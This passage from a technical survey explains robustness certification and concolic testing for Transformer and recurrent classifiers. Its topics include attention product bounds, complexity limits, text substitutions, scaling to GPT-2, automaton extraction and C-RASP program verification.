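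Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also prove that no method can do better using only the coefficients and the separate score ranges. In the toy example, their method would return the same 4.04, because the error there comes from treating the weights and values as independent. A tighter certificate requires information about how the weights and values vary together.

### Bounding the products

Attention also multiplies queries by keys, so certifiers have to bound these products too. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) write in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* that Shi and colleagues were the first to verify Transformers, in 2020, and bounded each product xy between two planes. Bonaert and colleagues followed in 2021 with a more efficient method based on zonotopes, which are symmetric shapes with flat faces. Wei and colleagues improved the bounds on the softmax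 in 2023.

The product xy can have more than one good linear upper bound. If x and y are both between 0 and 2, then xy is at most 2x and also at most 2y. At x = 0.5 and y = 2, the product is 1, the first bound gives 1, and the second gives 4. At x = 2 and y = 0.5, the second bound is exact. The smaller of the two bounds is always at least as tight as either one, but it isn't linear, so passing it through many layers would take exponentially more work.

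Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, write the smaller bound as

min(2x, 2y) = 2x − ReLU(2x − 2y)

and then use established methods for ReLU networks. Replacing ReLU(z) with the lower bound αz, for any α between 0 and 1, gives the plane (1 − α) · 2x + α · 2y. Their faster method chooses α = 0 or 1 for each product with a simple rule. The slower one treats every α as an adjustable parameter and improves them all by gradient descent, as in training, until the proof succeeds. Huang, Wei and colleagues also interpolate between the same two planes and optimise the mix for each problem. They report verifying 85% of the instances that existing methods could not verify.

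Liu and colleagues tested ten text classifiers on 140 tasks each and measured the largest change they could certify. Their new bounds made little difference on one-layer models. On six-layer models, their fast method certified changes up to 1.8 times as large as Shi and colleagues' method did, and their slow method up to 3.6 times as large. For six-layer models on one of the two datasets, Shi and colleagues' method took 11 seconds on average, the fast method 13 and the slow method 974. The same model can therefore look more or less robust depending on how much time is available for certification.

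Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, goes further and represents the product of each attention weight and the change in its token as a separate variable. This preserves the link between a head's attention weights and the changes in the tokens it attends to, which the toy certifier lost. The method uses the exponential itself as a lower bound on the attention weight and a chord as the upper bound, then solves one optimisation problem for the whole head.

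Ataei tested all 144 heads of the language model GPT-2 small and measured how far each bound overshot the worst output, as a percentage of the output's range. When every token could change by 1% of its length, the median overshoot was 217% for CROWN and 9.8% for the new method. When the query token stayed fixed, the medians were 11.3% and 2.2%. The new method took a median of 10 to 22 seconds per head, compared with about 0.02 seconds or less for CROWN. These certificates cover single heads, and a classifier would need bounds through all its layers.

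Ataei can compute the exact worst case efficiently when the query is fixed. This applies to much of the first layer in a one-coordinate search, because changing a single pixel token leaves the query fixed in every row except that token's own.

### Rounding errors in proofs

A certificate can be wrong if the arithmetic behind it is inaccurate. In a preliminary run, Ataei's solver returned upper bounds that were too low on 230 of 60,154 optimisation problems, by up to 0.00066, so the quantity being maximised could exceed its supposed maximum. Ataei now recalculates each bound from the solver's output in a way that remains valid if the solution is slightly wrong, and adds an allowance for rounding. On GPT-2 this raised the bounds by a median of only 0.0000002, so they lost almost no precision.

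Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi's proofs also apply to exact real numbers, but most of their reported results come from ordinary floating-point calculations. They describe a stricter calculation that uses interval arithmetic, rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up.

Even a correctly calculated certificate may not apply to the deployed model, which rounds its own intermediate results. As with the translated model, the label is safe if the certified lead is more than twice the largest difference between the verified and deployed models' scores for any class. That difference has to be bounded for every input in the region, so measuring it on a few test images isn't enough. A flip can be checked by running the deployed model once on the input that was found.

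### Limits on complete tools

A complete tool would decide every seed. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study how hard this is in *The Computational Complexity of Formal Reasoning for Encoder-Only Transformers*. They ask a simpler question, which is whether a Transformer encoder that accepts or rejects sequences accepts any sequence. Many robustness questions have this form, with "accept" meaning that a forbidden result occurs.

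For one class of encoders, no algorithm can always decide whether a given encoder accepts at least one input. These encoders take inputs of any length and attend only to the tokens with the highest score. A small ReLU network can adjust the scores, and each token's position encoding includes its position number and the sum of all position numbers so far. Such an encoder can check solutions to a tiling puzzle in which neighbouring tiles must match. No algorithm can decide for every such puzzle whether it has a solution, so none can decide for every corresponding encoder whether it accepts an input.

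The answer changes with the assumptions:

| Permitted input | Arithmetic and position encoding | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Any length | exact, or precision that grows with the logarithm of the length | undecidable |
| At most n symbols, with n written as n strokes | any computable encoder | decidable, but NP-hard for the class above |
| At most n symbols, with n written in binary | any computable encoder | decidable, but NEXPTIME-hard for the class above |
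| Any length | fixed number of bits, repeating position encoding | decidable, in NEXPTIME |
| Any length | fixed number of bits, position encoding need not repeat | NEXPTIME-hard |

NEXPTIME contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. No algorithm solves all cases of a NEXPTIME-hard problem in polynomial time. How n is written matters because a few binary digits can describe an enormous length.

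Hong and colleagues' image models always receive 1,024 pixels, so the undecidability result doesn't apply to them. With 8-bit images, there are only finitely many inputs, but checking them all is difficult because their number grows exponentially with the number of pixel values that may change.

Ataei proves that finding the worst output is NP-hard even for a single attention head with two tokens, if every entry of both tokens can vary within a range and one of the tokens supplies the query. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a bound within 0.5% of the output's range for all such heads. The proof encodes a hard graph problem in the corners of the two boxes formed by these ranges, so it needs many free entries. If only one coordinate can vary, the box is a line segment with two ends, and this source of difficulty disappears.

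Existing certifiers for Transformers avoid these limits by giving up completeness, so they can return "undecided" when a proof fails. A complete tool for fixed-size images is possible in principle, but its worst-case running time may grow exponentially with the number of free inputs. For encoders that accept sequences of any length, whether a complete tool can exist depends on details such as the arithmetic and the position encoding.

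## Applying the method to text and to larger sequence models

Hong and colleagues have applied their Transformer tester only to images, which the models process as sequences of tokens, for example 1,024 pixels. The abstract of the revised version also mentions recurrent architectures, but the experiments cover only the three small Transformers and two convolutional networks, ResNet18 and VGG16.

The Transformers' parameter counts are a poor measure of how much attention computation the tester had to handle. An attention block on tokens of three numbers has 15m + 3 parameters, where m is the value-vector length summed over all heads. The first version's two-layer model has m = 128, which gives 1,923 parameters per block. Nearly all of the one-layer model's 395,609 parameters are therefore probably in its fully connected layers.

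### The recurrent experiments of 2024

Yu and colleagues tested recurrent networks. Such a network carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network with gates that control what the state keeps. The table shows the share of seeds whose label PyCT flipped. Each attack used FIFO order, coordinates chosen by SHAP, and one hour of running time. After each round, PyCT again attacked the seeds whose labels had not flipped, with a larger budget.

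| Data | Network | Parameters | Accuracy | One coordinate | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one row of pixels per step | simple recurrent | 2,282 | 96.5% | 1% | 62% (32 pixels) |
| MNIST, one row of pixels per step | LSTM | 3,050 | 97.85% | 1% | 60% (32 pixels) |
| 20 days of Microsoft share prices | LSTM | 939 | 88.04% | 83.47% | 97.01% (8 values) |
| IMDb film reviews | LSTM | 53,301 | 85.09% | 0% | 0% (8 values) |

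On the two MNIST networks, choosing coordinates at random reduced the final success rates to 12% and 2%. Solving the newest path constraint first reduced them to 9% and 4%.

Many of the flipped predictions behind the high rate on share prices may be correct. The labels came from a simple rule: sell after three rising days, buy after three falling days, and otherwise do nothing. Changing one price can interrupt a run of rising days, which also changes the correct label.

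The paper's small worked example has two steps with two input numbers each, and only the first number of the second step is symbolic. The first step produces the state (0.34, 0.304). In the second step, the first neuron combines this state with the new inputs, x and −0.4:

0.34 · 1 + 0.304 · 2 + 0.1x − 0.4 · 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.028 + 0.1x.

The printed numbers leave out the tanh that a standard recurrent network applies after the first step. With the tanh, the constant would be about 0.997.

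Because the symbolic coordinate is in the last step, the example doesn't show what happens to a formula over time. Yu and colleagues' tanh returns a plain number, so if x were in the first step, the state would lose its formula before the second step, which would then add no guards. In the MNIST networks, a pixel in the top row can therefore produce guards only in the first of 28 steps. The count recorded for the one successful single-pixel attack on the simple recurrent network is consistent with this, at 284 path constraints per run, or about nine for each of the network's 32 neurons. So the tool can run a recurrent network on a long sequence, but its formulas don't track how a change in one step affects the next.

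Runs on the film reviews also became much slower with more symbolic numbers. Yu and colleagues allowed 12 hours for each of seven reviews. A single run of the network took 890 seconds on average with one symbolic number and 20,798 seconds, or nearly six hours, with ten. With 100 or more, no run finished. None of the searches flipped a label. For two reviews, the search with one symbolic number solved every path constraint it had recorded, but this does not prove robustness because the formulas end at the first gates.

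### Why words are different from pixels

A language model first replaces each word, or part of a word, with a list of numbers from a table, called its embedding. On IMDb, Yu and colleagues ran PyCT after this step, so its input was 500 embeddings of 32 numbers each, and a one-coordinate budget allowed it to change one of these 16,000 numbers. The changed list is almost never the embedding of a real word, so even a flipped classification would not have given them a changed review.

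Making the word itself symbolic doesn't help much. A word enters the program as an integer that selects a row of the table, and Python's list lookup returns that row as ordinary numbers with no formula attached. A programmer could replace the lookup with a chain of if-statements, one for each word in the vocabulary. PyCT would then record guards such as `word == 4071`, but reversing them one by one would mean trying every word.

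The tester could instead let the solver change the embedding and then pick the nearest real word. Suppose a toy sentiment classifier calls a review negative when the first number of one word's embedding is below 0.1, and the table contains these entries:

- good: (0.9, 0.2)
- fine: (0.6, 0.3)
- watchable: (0.05, 0.9)
- bad: (−0.8, 0.1)

Starting from "good", the solver might return (0, 0.2), which flips the label. The nearest word to that point is "fine", at a distance of 0.61, but it doesn't flip the label. "Watchable" does flip it while keeping the review favourable, but it is 0.70 away, so rounding to the nearest word misses a real weakness in the classifier.

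Replacing "good" with "bad" in a film review flips the label, but it also reverses the meaning of the review, so the new label is correct. Changing a single word can reverse a sentence in this way, whereas a small change to one pixel usually leaves the subject of a picture recognisable. The tester therefore needs a list of acceptable substitutes for each position. The list must depend on the sentence, since "fine" can replace "good" in a film review but not in "a good for sale".

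### Solving, enumerating or certifying substitutions

Once there is a list, the solver can choose from it directly. Give each of the k candidates for a position a variable bⱼ that is 0 or 1, and require exactly one of them to be 1. The embedding is then

b₁E₁ + b₂E₂ + … + b_kE_k,

where Eⱼ is the embedding of candidate j. Every solution is a real sentence, so no rounding is necessary.

When only one position varies, this encoding has no advantage over enumeration. At most one of the variables can be 1, so the product of any two is 0, and each attention score in the first layer can take only k known values. Running the model on all k sentences is simpler and avoids the errors from the concretized softmax. The number of combinations grows quickly with more positions. The table shows this for a model that classifies 2,740 inputs per second, the rate used earlier for small image models.

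| Permitted change | Changed texts | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One of 10 words, 8 substitutes each | 80 | 0.03 seconds |
| Up to two of those words | 2,960 | 1.1 seconds |
| Any of those 10 words | 3.5 billion | 15 days |
| One word in a 500-word review, any of 30,000 dictionary entries | 15 million | 1.5 hours |

Enumeration is the best choice for the first two rows and often for the last. A solver is worthwhile when many words may change together, because one unsatisfiable answer can exclude a whole group of combinations. After the first softmax, that answer is only approximate, so the excluded group may contain real flips. Searching over embeddings and rounding is most useful as a source of hints, for example to find the positions where the model is sensitive before enumerating substitutes there.

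A certifier can cover all combinations at once by drawing a box around the embeddings of the permitted words at each position and proving that the label is constant throughout. But the box also contains points that don't correspond to any word. If two candidates have the embeddings (0, 1) and (1, 0), their box includes (1, 1). A model that changes its label when the two numbers add up to more than 1.5 gives both words the same label, but the proof fails because the label changes at (1, 1). If the certifier instead allows small changes in every direction around a word's embedding, the region may contain no other word, so a successful proof would not show that any substitution is safe.

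### Components that a full Transformer adds

The Transformers in the revised version combine attention blocks with fully connected layers. Language models and large image Transformers contain several other parts, which affect the solver in different ways.

Residual connections (skip connections) create no guards and keep linear formulas linear. PyCT has already run them in ResNet18. They also help slightly, because the copied input keeps its exact formula while the attention output has an approximate one.

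**Positional encodings** give the model each token's position. The simplest kind adds fixed numbers to each embedding, which changes only the constants in the formulas. Rotary encodings, common in language models, multiply queries and keys by fixed coefficients that depend on the position. They also add no guards, and the attention scores stay at degree two.

**Layer normalization** rescales each token by subtracting the mean of its entries and dividing by their standard deviation, a square root. It contains no comparisons and so adds no guards, but the formulas are no longer polynomials. Take a token (v, 0) with v = 2. Its mean is v/2 and its standard deviation is 1, so a tester that concretizes the square root records v/2 for the first entry. At v = 0.5 this formula gives 0.25. The true result is 1, and it is 1 for every positive v, because the standard deviation shrinks along with v. (Real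 implementations add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.)

The solver can handle the square root exactly if a new variable r replaces it, with the constraints r² = v²/4 and r > 0. This keeps the problem in polynomial arithmetic, but each normalized token that depends on v needs its own r. Before the first attention layer, this adds one unknown. After that layer, all 1,024 tokens may need one, and the previous sections showed how much trouble even a second unknown causes.

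**GELU** (Gaussian error linear unit) is a smooth replacement for ReLU. It multiplies x by the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. At x = 2 that probability is 0.977, so concretizing it gives the formula 0.977x. At x = −1 this formula returns −0.977 instead of the correct −0.159. Replacing ReLU with GELU also removes guards, because GELU has no branch. In a Transformer that uses GELU throughout, the row-maximum loop may be the only remaining source of guards. A programmer can add threshold tests to the GELU code, as Yu and colleagues did for tanh, but the chosen thresholds then determine which inputs the solver looks for.

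Causal masks, used in models that generate text, prevent a token from attending to later ones. If the code skips the masked scores, the number of first-layer guards falls by half. For L tokens and a change to token s, the rows before s contain no v, row s has s − 1 guards, and each of the L − s later rows has at least one, so each head has at least L − 1 guards. For 1,024 tokens, the minimum per head is 1,023 and the maximum is 523,776. Many programs instead add a huge negative number to masked scores and compare them anyway. PyCT would record extra guards for these comparisons that practically no input can reverse, and each could require a solver call.

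### How far the method is from a language model

GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads each and reads up to 1,024 tokens. If masked scores are skipped, changing one number in the last token's embedding would produce 1,023 guards in each of the 144 heads, or 147,312 in total. Changing the first token also affects every later token, so from the second layer on, all 523,776 comparisons in each head become guards, about 69 million across those 11 layers.

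A single run would also take very long. GPT-2 small has about 85 million weights outside its embedding tables and uses nearly all of them once per token, so a full input takes 87 billion multiplications. Yu and colleagues' LSTM needed about 26 million multiplications per review and took 890 seconds. At that speed, one run of GPT-2 would take 34 days. The revised tool must be considerably faster, since it ran ResNet18 and VGG16, with 11 and 15 million parameters, under a 900-second limit. But even at a hundred times the LSTM's speed, a run would take about eight hours. Hong and colleagues leave larger image Transformers and richer ways of forming tokens to future work.

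Text adds another difficulty that faster hardware wouldn't solve. The number of tokens is an ordinary integer, fixed by the seed, so no path constraint describes inserting or deleting a word. The tester can restart with a seed of another length, but it can't cover all lengths that way.

### Extracting an automaton

Some methods handle inputs of any length by analysing a simpler model in place of the network. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) learns a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states, by running a recurrent network on chosen strings and correcting the automaton where the two disagree. A finite automaton works on a limited set of symbols, so it can't compare arbitrary numbers such as prices.

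A register automaton can, because it also stores a few earlier values. *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rising market, in which each new peak and each new trough is higher than the last. Three registers are enough to store the last trough, the last peak and the previous price. The automaton accepts 0, −1, 5, 3, 7, 9, 6, 8, which has peaks at 5 and 9 and troughs at −1, 3 and 6.

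Their checker determines whether any sequence of any length within a given distance of the seed changes the automaton's output. The check is exact because only a finite set of values matters. The automaton only compares numbers, so the smallest change that alters its output always moves values to or right beside a number in the seed, a constant in the automaton or one of two outer bounds. The checker builds a graph of all automaton states and register contents over these values, where the length of each edge is the distance that change adds, and computes the shortest path to a different output. For a fixed number of registers, this takes polynomial time.

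The result is exact for the automaton but not for the network it imitates. The tool therefore draws 600 fresh sequences and rejects the automaton if it disagrees with the network on more than 30. Passing this test gives 95% confidence that the two agree on at least 90% of inputs from the same distribution. The tool also runs the checker on the sequences where they agree. A nearby sequence that flips both labels is a confirmed label flip for the network. If only the automaton's label flips, the sequence becomes a new training example.

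Acceptance doesn't guarantee that the network is robust, since the network may still change its label where the automaton doesn't. The stated confidence applies to one round of validation, but the experiments allowed up to ten. Adding up the error probabilities for ten rounds lowers the confidence for the whole procedure to less than 50%. By the paper's formula, about 461 more samples per round would restore the original confidence.

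Hong, Jiang and colleagues tested LSTMs and Transformers on 19 tasks with five distance measures, for a total of 190 combinations. The tool accepted an automaton as robust in 38, found a genuine flip in 142 and reached no conclusion in 10. It found flips in all 38 combinations that used dynamic time warping, which allows values to repeat without adding to the distance. In 36 of these, the flip involved a change in sequence length, so a tester with a fixed input length would have missed it. Not all of the flips are mistakes by the network. In the task of recognising strictly increasing sequences, for example, repeating a value turns 1, 2 into 1, 1, 2 at a distance of zero, and the correct answer changes from yes to no.

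### Proving properties of C-RASP programs

C-RASP is a small programming language built around counting, which attention does well. A C-RASP program for balanced brackets counts the opening and closing brackets up to each position. It accepts the string if the closing count never exceeds the opening count and the two are equal at the end.

*Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) translates such programs into Lustre, a language for processing endless streams of values. Each count becomes a variable that increases by 0 or 1 at each step. Kind2, a model checker that uses SMT solvers, can then try to prove that two programs reading the same stream always give the same answer, or that one accepts only what the other accepts. A proof holds for every input length, and if Kind2 finds that the property is false, it returns a string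 that violates it. No algorithm can settle all such problems, so Kind2 may run without reaching an answer.

The tool can also write programs by randomly changing a candidate and testing it on 1,000 labelled strings. In one experiment, it searched for a smaller program equivalent to a given one and used Kind2 to confirm that the two were equivalent. It succeeded for 15 of 18 languages within 300 seconds.

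These proofs concern programs rather than trained networks, and their connection to Transformers is theoretical. According to *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024), Transformers can learn tasks that C-RASP expresses in a way that generalizes to inputs longer than those in training. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) notes that this guarantee assumes an idealized learning model. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) cites a result that no algorithm can always compute how long the training inputs must be. A Transformer trained on balanced brackets may therefore fail where the verified program succeeds.

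Jiang and colleagues leave robustness to future work and suggest measuring changes by the number of replaced or edited symbols. For replacements, their translation needs little modification. Two copies of the program would read separate streams, a counter would track how many positions differ, and Kind2 would try to prove that the answers agree whenever the count is at most one. For balanced brackets, this check would fail even for a correct program, because replacing one bracket in a balanced string always unbalances it. A useful robustness check must allow only replacements that should leave the answer unchanged, just as a check on a text classifier needs a list of acceptable substitutes.
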